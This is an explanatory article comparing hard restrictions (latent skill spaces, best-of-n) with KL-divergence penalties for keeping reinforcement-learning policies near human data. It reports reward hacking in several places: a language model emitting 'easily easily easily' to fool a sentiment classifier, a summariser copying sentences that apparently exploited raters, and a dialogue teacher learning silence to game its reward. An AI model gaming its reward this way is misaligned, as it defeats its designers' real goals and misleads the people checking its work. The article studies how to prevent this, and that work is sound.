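# Restricting a policy to learned skills or penalising its divergence from a reference: resistance to reward exploitation and cost in performance

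## Two ways to keep a trained policy close to human data

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule (the reward) scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including behaviour that the rule's designers never wanted. A common remedy is to keep the program close to recordings of people, such as motion capture or human-written text. Engineers can restrict the program to behaviour that a model of those recordings can produce, or they can leave its behaviour unrestricted and deduct points as it diverges from the model.

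A simulated swordfighter shows why it is useful to keep a policy close to human data. In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave the humanoid character the task of moving to a target location. The reward was exp(−0.5d²), where d is the distance in metres between the target and the character's pelvis. This gives 1 at the target, about 0.61 a metre away and almost nothing at three metres. It has no term for walking, balance or looking human. Characters that learned the task without human data often flung themselves at the target with erratic, energetic movements, because that got them there sooner. These movements earn more reward than walking but are useless for a film or a game.

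Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, note that rewarding symmetry, stability or low effort can make simulated motion more realistic, but such rules do not suit every behaviour and often need rebalancing for each new task. Natural movement is easier to record than to define. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, point out that robots trained in simulation with an under-specified reward often learn physically infeasible strategies that fail on the real machine. They used a few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd to give a four-legged robot an energy-efficient gait, so the reference data sometimes comes from animals rather than humans.

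### Policies, proxies and references

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the current state. Training adjusts this rule. For the humanoid, the state describes the body's pose and speed, and an action sets target angles for the joints. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

The swordfighter's distance formula is a proxy reward, which is a reward that training optimises but that only approximates the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want, in this case something like reaching the target the way a person would. Proxy exploitation means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective.

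Even a sensible proxy can fail. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from traffic control, where a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The designers want to cut total commuting time but might reward average speed instead. Speed looks like a sensible proxy because, among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed goes with less commuting time. That correlation can break down once a policy optimises speed so hard that it no longer drives as people ordinarily do.

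Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a "base policy" visits. Elsewhere, their definition lets the proxy and the true reward diverge without limit. Their base policy corresponds to the reference policy, which engineers fit to human data and use to anchor the trained policy. If the proxy is trustworthy near the reference policy and of unknown quality elsewhere, it makes sense to keep the trained policy near the reference. That is most of the case for anchoring, but it is incomplete because correlation is weaker than agreement, and the proxy scores even some ordinary behaviour too high.

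Laidlaw and colleagues use the term reward hacking only when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward below what the reference policy achieves, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same threshold. Proxy exploitation is broader, because a policy can beat its reference on the true objective and still get part of its proxy score by exploiting flaws in the proxy.

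### Restricting what the policy can produce

A hard restriction limits what the policy can do, regardless of the reward. In character animation and robotics, it usually works by changing what the policy controls. Engineers first train a network on the recordings to turn the current state and a latent code z, a short list of numbers, into an action. Training pushes the network to produce movement like the recordings for every code, and different movements for different codes, so that one code produces a sword swing and another a shield bash. The engineers then freeze the network and use it as the decoder. The codes it can take make up the latent space.

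For each new task, researchers train a second network, the high-level policy, which takes the state and the goal as input and selects a code. The task reward changes only this network, so however strongly it favours flinging, the decoder still produces every joint movement. The high-level policy also has fewer values to set. In *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it picks 48 numbers at each step, where direct control would need 153.

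In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort existing latent motion spaces into two main families. The first, which includes ASE, uses a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish recorded motion from simulated motion while the decoder learns to produce motion that the discriminator misclassifies as recorded. In the second, which includes PULSE, engineers train a controller to follow motion-capture clips, then compress its skills into codes from which a decoder can rebuild the actions.

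Freezing the decoder is not enough by itself, because it is reliable on codes like those it was trained on and an unrestricted high-level policy can choose others. *PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020), a method for learning robot control from a fixed dataset, therefore keeps every number in the code within two standard deviations of the mean of the distribution assumed for the codes. In ASE, Peng and colleagues put all codes on the surface of a sphere, where no code can be far from those used in training.

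A hard restriction to learned skills does not guarantee human-looking motion. Tan and colleagues found that random codes sometimes made PULSE's humanoid fall over. The ASE character jittered when its high-level policy changed codes abruptly, although each code on its own was meant to give natural motion.

Best-of-n restricts outputs to samples from the reference policy, without retraining that policy. As *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the algorithm draws n outputs independently from the reference policy, computes the proxy reward of each, and returns the one with the highest. With n = 1, this is the same as the reference policy. A larger n optimises the proxy more strongly and takes more computation, but no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Filtering is a looser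 method that discards samples that fail a check and may return any of the rest. In robotics, Zhou and colleagues describe a similar earlier method, BCQ, which samples actions from a model of the dataset, perturbs them slightly, and looks for the one with the highest learned value estimate.

Samples from the reference policy can still exploit the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many samples is often one whose proxy reward is too high. As n grows, the true reward can rise and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

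### Charging the policy for leaving the reference

The soft route leaves every action open and puts a price on unusual ones. The usual price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an input x and an output y,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

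where π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy. In words: take the trained policy's own outputs, ask of each how many times likelier it is than under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of the answers. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. Because the average runs over what the trained policy does, abandoning half of the reference policy's repertoire is cheap, while taking up something that the reference policy almost never does is expensive.

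Training then maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where r is usually a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the second term is included because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. For a language model, the penalty is usually applied at each token, and the reward model's score is added at the end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the policy can still improve its reward, but is penalised for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

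The penalty weight β determines how strongly the objective discourages divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that one in a hundred of the reference policy's drafts flatters the reader, and that the reward model scores flattering drafts two points higher than all others. A policy that always flatters has a KL divergence from the reference of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty for this is less than half a point, and the best policy under the objective flatters almost always. At β = 1 the penalty is 4.6 points, which exceeds the two points gained by flattering. The best policy, which reweights the reference by an exponential of the reward, then flatters in about 7% of drafts. As β approaches zero, the penalty stops constraining the policy. A large β keeps the policy close to human data but gives up reward, including reward for real improvements.

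In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a language model for continuing book passages in a way that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. Without a penalty for diverging from the reference, the model continued quite different passages with the same string of near-random words, including "easily easily easily", and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness still produced gibberish. With the penalty, letting the policy move further from the reference raised the reward but made the text less natural.

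Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to protect the reward model and also to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their human raters judged only style. The data provides part of the true objective that the reward leaves out, as motion capture does for the swordfighter.

Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to steer towards a chosen KL value. This makes the penalty act like a limit on average divergence, so a policy can still diverge far on a few outputs if it stays close to the reference on the rest.

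Character animators often use a different soft constraint. In AMP, Peng and colleagues add a style reward to the task reward, based on a discriminator's score of how closely a movement resembles the reference clips. The style reward serves the same purpose as a KL penalty, with the discriminator's score in place of KL divergence.

### Two questions and three comparisons

Every anchor raises the same two questions: how well does it resist proxy exploitation, and what does it cost in task performance?

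Testing resistance to reward exploitation requires a measure other than the proxy reward, and a good one is hard to find. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise text, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Human raters preferred these summaries even to ones that people had written. The raters may have been using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the policy had learned to exploit them. The KL penalty was in force throughout, but it does little to prevent copying because the copied sentences are ordinary human text.

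The loss in performance is also hard to measure. On most of the swordfighter's tasks, a policy trained from scratch, with no anchor to human data, earned more reward than the restricted policy, but part of that lead came from the flinging. When the proxy reward is the only measure of performance, a drop in it can mean that the anchor blocked a useful skill, which counts against the anchor, or that it blocked a trick, which counts in its favour.

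How much performance a policy loses by staying close to human data also depends on whether the data suits the task. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that a style reward applied uniformly over mixed clips can pull a humanoid towards irrelevant motions, such as walking when a distant target calls for a run. They gave more weight to the clips that suited the current situation, and task reward rose on all five of their tasks. Some of the performance loss that people attribute to anchoring comes from anchoring to the wrong part of the data.

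Published experiments on these questions make three kinds of comparison, which are easy to confuse. Most compare an anchored policy with an unanchored one. The gibberish experiment did this, and so did a test in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), where a simulated rat had to rear up and hold its head at a target height for a second. The policy trained from scratch never reached the target. SCAMPER, the paper's method, was the only one to solve the task consistently within the training budget. Here the anchor did not reduce performance, and it made the task learnable. But the target was set at the greatest rearing height in the training data, so the data already included examples of reaching it. Comparing an anchored policy with an unanchored one also does not show whether a different anchor would have done better.

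Far fewer studies compare hard and soft anchors directly. In AMP, Peng and colleagues trained a latent-space controller, a hard anchor, on the same clips as their style reward, a soft one, and compared both with a baseline trained from scratch. Both anchors gave far more lifelike motion than the baseline. Policies using the latent space learned new tasks faster, but only after a pre-training stage of 300 million samples that the style reward did not need. They also produced some unnatural motion when the high-level policy chose codes unlike those from pre-training, which the style reward was better at preventing. This is modest evidence for the soft anchor, because naturalness was judged from the paper's own video and the style reward came from a discriminator, so the result does not carry over directly to a KL penalty.

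A third group of experiments combines the two methods. In ASE, Peng and colleagues kept the decoder and added a small style reward from a discriminator frozen after pre-training, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for the task reward. Policies trained against a fixed discriminator often learn to exploit its flaws. The paper reports that the decoder restricted the policy enough to largely prevent this, and that the style reward smoothed out the jitter that the decoder allowed. Peng and colleagues compared this combination with the decoder alone, so the result shows what the style reward adds to the decoder but not how well the style reward would work without it.

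## What each method can and cannot rule out

A constructed example shows what each anchor guarantees, regardless of how well a particular training run goes. Suppose that, when given a request, a reference policy produces an exploit with probability 0.0001 and otherwise behaves ordinarily. Ordinary behaviour earns a proxy reward of 0, while the exploit earns 5 but is worthless to the designers. The anchors can then be compared by how often a policy produces the exploit when it optimises the proxy reward as well as its anchor permits.

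### The KL-penalised optimum

For a KL penalty the answer has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For one fixed input, the policy has to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while its probabilities sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

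$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

and solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The earlier example of flattering drafts relied on this same exponential reweighting.

In the constructed case the exploit's probability is therefore

$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{5/\beta}}{0.0001\,e^{5/\beta}+0.9999}$$

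At β = 1, the exponential factor is about 148 and the policy exploits with probability 0.015. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 0.69. At β = 0.25, the factor is about 485 million and the probability is above 0.999. Halving β squares the factor, so the policy goes from rarely exploiting to mostly exploiting within a narrow range of β, and it exploits about half the time near β = 0.54. Designers cannot calculate that value in advance because it depends on the exploit's reward and its probability under the reference policy, and if they knew those, they could correct the reward instead.

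*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this interpretation, a KL penalty never rules out an exploit that the reference can produce, because a large enough reward outweighs any prior above zero, however low. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the formula also holds for whole trajectories when the environment is deterministic. Text generation is such a case because each new token is appended to the previous ones.

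### Best-of-n and the density ratio

Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever at least one of the n samples contains it, because nothing else scores as high. Each sample has a 0.0001 chance of containing the exploit, so best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This probability is 0.0016 at n = 16 and 0.095 at n = 1,000, and it does not reach 0.5 until n is about 6,900.

The density ratio is the number of times likelier a behaviour is under the trained policy than under the reference. Here it is just under 16 in the first case and about 952 in the second. It never exceeds n, because the algorithm can return an output only if one of its n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs have the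 same reward:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula subtracts the chance that all n draws score lower than y from the chance that none scores higher. It depends on how the rewards rank, not on their size, so an exploit that ranks first comes out equally often whether its reward is 5 or 5,000.

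Researchers often use another formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, to measure how far best-of-n moves from its reference. To derive it, rank all possible outputs on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If outputs are so varied that no draw ever repeats, the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹ on that scale, and the average logarithm of this density is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is in general only an upper bound, too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely output. For long texts δ is tiny and the formula is nearly exact. It can be far too high when a few outputs have most of the probability. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. In the constructed case, the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91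 for n = 1,000, but the true values are about 0.003 and 0.56. Using this formula to compare best-of-n with a KL penalty "at equal KL" is therefore reliable only if the outputs are varied enough.

### A limit on support and a cap on the ratio

A latent space gives a different kind of answer. If some code makes the frozen decoder produce the exploit, the high-level policy can choose that code every time, and the exploit's probability can reach 1. It does not matter that a randomly drawn code would produce the exploit only once in ten thousand draws. If no code decodes to the exploit, its probability is 0, however large the reward. (Where the decoder adds random noise to its actions, the ceiling is the highest probability that any one code gives to the exploit.)

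"Hard restriction" therefore covers two different guarantees. A latent space limits which behaviours have any probability at all (the support), and leaves the policy free to choose among them. Best-of-n caps how much more likely a behaviour can become than it was under the reference (the density ratio), but excludes nothing that the reference might do. The idea of a cap goes back to the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of a reference distribution's actions, so its expected harm is at most ten times the reference's. By the same reasoning, the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times that of a single sample, for any harm and any proxy reward.

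| Anchor | Exploit's probability, reward 5 | Exploit's probability, reward 10 | Density ratio, reward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 146 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.69 | above 0.999 | 6,878 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | about 10,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 16 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 952 |
| Latent space, a code for the exploit exists | up to 1 | up to 1 | up to 10,000 |
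| Latent space, no such code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only two outcomes, the probability of one of them describes a policy completely, so best-of-1,000 is the same policy as a KL-penalised one with β of about 0.72. But the methods fail under different conditions. The KL penalty fails to prevent the exploit if the exploit's reward is larger than the designers expected, whereas best-of-n fails only if the exploit is more common in the reference than they expected. The latent space fails if the exploit was in the motion data, or if the decoder learned to produce it anyway.

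### The same arithmetic for rare good behaviour

These calculations do not depend on the exploit being bad. If the exploit were instead an excellent solution that the reference finds once in ten thousand attempts, a penalty of β = 1 would still hold it to 1.5% of outputs, and best-of-16 would return it in 0.16%. Anchoring therefore reduces performance through the same formula that provides the protection. A latent space makes the solution either freely available or impossible, depending on the decoder.

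Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, treat this as a question of coverage, meaning whether the reference gives high-reward outputs enough probability. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, point out that under a KL penalty, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities at the optimum equals their ratio under the reference times e to the power of their reward difference over β. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the same ratio they had under the reference. If the reference makes one output 10,000 times rarer than another, the rarer one needs a reward 9.2β higher to become equally likely.

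A policy usually has both a good and a bad way to raise its reward, so the constructed case can be extended with a real improvement that has reference probability 0.01 and proxy reward 3. For β between about 0.43 and 0.65, the KL-penalised policy produces the improvement more often than anything else, but the exploit still makes up roughly a tenth or more of its outputs over that whole range. Best-of-100 produces the improvement 63% of the time and the exploit 1%. If the improvement instead earns 5 and the exploit 5.1, a KL penalty that reaches the same 63% produces the exploit 0.7% of the time, while best-of-100 stays at 1%. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards and ignores the gaps between them, which helps when the exploit's reward is extreme and hurts slightly when it is close to the improvement's.

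He and colleagues measured how a KL penalty affected Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator they trained on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers and places. The model scored 0.63 before training. After 2,000 training steps, it scored 0.94 without the penalty and 0.81 with a penalty of β = 0.01. A separate model of human preferences, which was not used in training, ranked the two trained versions in the opposite order. It scored the pictures 9.70 before training, 6.91 after training without the penalty and 10.17 after training with it. The penalty therefore lowered the GenEval score, the proxy reward, by 0.13, but much of that lost reward probably did not reflect better pictures.

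A second test comes closer to showing a real loss in performance. He and colleagues trained the generator on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. Training without a penalty raised this to 28%, and β = 0.01 raised it to 27%, but β = 0.04 raised it only to 9%. The heavier penalty removed about two thirds of the gain, though slower learning may explain part of the gap because all the runs had the same number of steps. GARDO, the paper's own method, penalises only the roughly 10% of samples whose proxy reward most exceeds the scores from two other reward models. It also moves the reference forward during training and adds a bonus for variety. It scored 0.95 on GenEval and drew ten objects 38% of the time, with a preference rating of 9.27, a little below the untrained model's. He and colleagues tested no hard restriction, so the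 experiment shows only how performance changes with the strength of the penalty and where it is applied.

### Where the reference gives no probability

A KL penalty can in principle exclude behaviour completely. If the trained policy gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference, the KL divergence is infinite. For any β above zero, the penalty is then infinite too, so the optimal policy never produces that output. In theory, this limits the policy's support just as a latent space does.

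A KL penalty can rule out an action completely only if the reference policy gives it zero probability, which is rare in practice. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, however small, and a robot policy that samples its actions from a Gaussian distribution gives every action some density. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the KL-penalised optimum. The paper presents this as a benefit because it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, but it also means that the penalty does not completely rule out any action.

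When a reference policy gives some actions almost no probability, the divergence penalty can make training unstable. In a continuous-control experiment, *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept the reference's average action at 60% of the best possible performance while reducing the spread around it. The KL term and the training gradients exploded, training became unstable, and performance fell. The nearly infinite penalty applied as strongly to slightly better actions as to dangerous ones.

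The reference is also only a model of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator must give some probability to acts its demonstrators would never commit, because it has not seen enough to exclude them. If a person never performs some act, and a model of that person gives the act a probability of one in a million, then a policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. The penalty therefore cannot rule out acts that the model allows only because it is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy is near-optimal for the proxy reward while keeping a small total KL divergence from the imitator, and the bound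 on that divergence does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen.

One experiment tested the intuition by having Mixtral, an open language model, play both a teacher and a student in conversation. The teacher was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. Its total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per conversation, because a fixed penalty per token had either stopped all learning or failed to restrain the policy once it found a rewarding trick. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, but after them the original Mixtral also predicted silence, so each further one added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher partly learned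 the same behaviour. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to do consistently what the reference would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The result is not catastrophic. The experiment compared KL budgets only with the untrained model, so it does not show that a hard restriction would have done better. However, best-of-16 over whole conversations would have kept any such pattern to at most 16 times its original frequency. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that withholds probability wherever its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree, and asks for human help instead. Nobody yet knows a practical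 way to build one.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

KL divergence is only weakly sensitive to how rare a behaviour is. In the original two-outcome case, a KL divergence of 1 nat allows the exploit to take up about 15% of outputs. If the exploit were 10,000 times rarer, at one in a hundred million, the same divergence would still allow about 7%, whereas under best-of-n the exploit would become 10,000 times less common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) takes this weakness to its limit in a set of theorems that depend heavily on their premises.

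The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the error in the reward. The result depends on the tail of X under the reference policy, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while errors that follow a power law are heavy-tailed.

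Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail when errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that the reward depends only on the final state, which fits a language model scored on its finished text. They do not assume that the error and the utility are independent. Under these conditions, for any reward target and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. As the divergence shrinks towards zero, the true utility of these policies approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

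The proof works by making very large rewards slightly more common. If rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 15, with a divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above 100,000 to one in ten thousand also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. With a light tail that falls as e⁻ᵗ, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to one in a hundred adds about 10 to the average with a divergence of about 10 nats, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain. In the closed form, a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

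The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together in an ordinary penalised run. They are more worried about runs that cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the reward is large, a policy trained this way gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

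The favourable theorem requires more assumptions. If the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, utility has no upper limit, and the proxy reward varies continuously, then true utility under the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, while diverging from the reference policy by about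 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove one. Still, on the available evidence, these reward models fall outside the catastrophic case.

The weaker premise is that the reward's errors are independent of true quality. Other experiments find that heavy optimisation of small reward models lowers true quality, which the favourable theorem rules out, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are linked. In their example of how this could happen, true utility is normally distributed and the reward has errors only on outputs of middling quality, where it is too high as often as too low. The reward is then unbiased at every level of quality and has light tails. But the highest proxy rewards go to middling outputs with large positive errors, so strong selection produces only average quality.

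They prove nothing about best-of-n itself, but they analyse a close relative that accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average utility to the reference's level. If errors are independent and their tail is lighter than any exponential, raising the threshold increases average utility without limit. Replacing a penalty with selection therefore does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors in the limit. At a fixed n, though, best-of-n's ratio cap keeps the average proxy reward bounded.

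Rényi divergences provide penalties between these two. A higher order α gives more weight to large density ratios. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence of best-of-n for every order, and as the order grows the bound approaches log n, matching the ratio cap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 prevents unlimited reward inflation for a class of heavy-tailed rewards whose tails are lighter than a power law. A bounded reward also prevents it, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create a new error. If a trading program's rewards are clipped, an enormous loss is penalised no more than a loss at the clipping limit.

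### From single steps to whole trajectories

So far each output has been a single choice, but a robot or dialogue agent makes many choices in a row, and a limit on each one can be a very weak limit on the whole sequence. Suppose the exploit takes ten steps, each of which the reference takes with probability 0.4, so the full sequence has a probability of about 0.0001. Best-of-2 over complete sequences at most doubles that, to 0.0002. If the algorithm instead picks the better of two actions at every step, and the proxy always prefers the exploit's action, each step has a probability of 0.64 and the full sequence about 0.01. Both methods sample the same number of actions, but the cap on how many times more likely the exploit can become rises from 2 to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Taylor found a related weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

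A decoder likewise guarantees only that each action resembles the training data in the current state. It does not constrain the result of a long sequence of such actions, so abrupt code changes can cause jitter, and a humanoid can walk naturally to the wrong place.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied this problem for soft penalties. They compare policies by their occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, its actions hardly differ from the reference's, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in actions stays small, while a penalty on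 differences in occupancy grows because the policy now spends its time in states that the reference rarely visits.

They also prove that almost no time-averaged penalty on action probabilities can guarantee that the true reward stays above the reference policy's. In their counterexample, a rare action leads irreversibly from one state to a worse one that the proxy overrates, and the trained policy doubles the probability of that action. As the time horizon grows, the action becomes rarer at each step and the average penalty shrinks towards zero. But doubling the probability still raises the worse state's share of the time spent in these two states from a half to about two thirds. The guarantee fails partly because the penalty is averaged, since the divergence summed over the whole run does not shrink to zero. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise developers to monitor total KL divergence instead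 of the divergence per token.

For occupancy measures Laidlaw and colleagues do obtain a guarantee. If the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, and Δ stands for an improvement over the reference in standard deviations, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² divergence is the trained policy's average density ratio minus one. It grows with the ratio, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. In the two-outcome case, a policy that always exploits has a KL divergence of 9.2 and a χ² divergence of 9,999. If the bracket is above zero, the true reward has certainly improved. This guarantee covers only policies that stay within the reference's support, and in some environments no policy can make the bracket positive, even where the true reward could be improved.

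In the insulin simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, about the same as no training. A KL penalty on occupancy gave −48.9 and a χ² penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the two kinds of KL penalty gave similar results, −1.33 and −1.25, and both improved on the reference's −2.28, so action penalties do not always fail. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight for each method, but designers would not have that reward. They also had to estimate occupancy with a discriminator network, since no simple formula gives it.

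*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested occupancy penalties in four small gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. It compared a safe starting policy, an exploiting policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both others. A weight heavy enough to stop the exploit also cancelled the real improvement, much as a small β and a large β failed in opposite ways in the constructed case.

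Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when a language model writes a single answer, the KL divergence of its actions, summed over the tokens, equals the KL divergence of its occupancy. This holds because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The equality fails once the model converses over several turns or uses tools, because the replies it receives are partly random and small changes in its wording can lead to very different situations.

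## ASE: a simulated swordfighter restricted to learned skills

The swordfighter that flings itself at its target comes from the baseline experiments for Adversarial Skill Embeddings (ASE), a system in which the task reward can influence the character's movements only through a frozen decoder. Peng and colleagues measured performance on five tasks with and without the decoder, so their results show how much this hard restriction reduces performance. The character is a humanoid with a sword attached to its right hand and a shield to its left arm.

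### Learning the decoder

The reference data consists of 187 motion-capture clips, about 30 minutes in total. Some show walking and running, and others show a gladiator fighting with sword and shield. Nobody labelled the clips or divided them into skills. Pre-training treats them as one pool of transitions, each a pair of consecutive states (s, s′).

The decoder π(a | s, z) takes the current state s and a code z of 64 numbers, and produces an action a. Its training objective has two parts:

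$$\max_{\pi}\; -D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(d^{\pi}(s,s')\,\|\,d^{\mathcal{M}}(s,s')\big)+\beta\, I(s,s';z\mid\pi)$$

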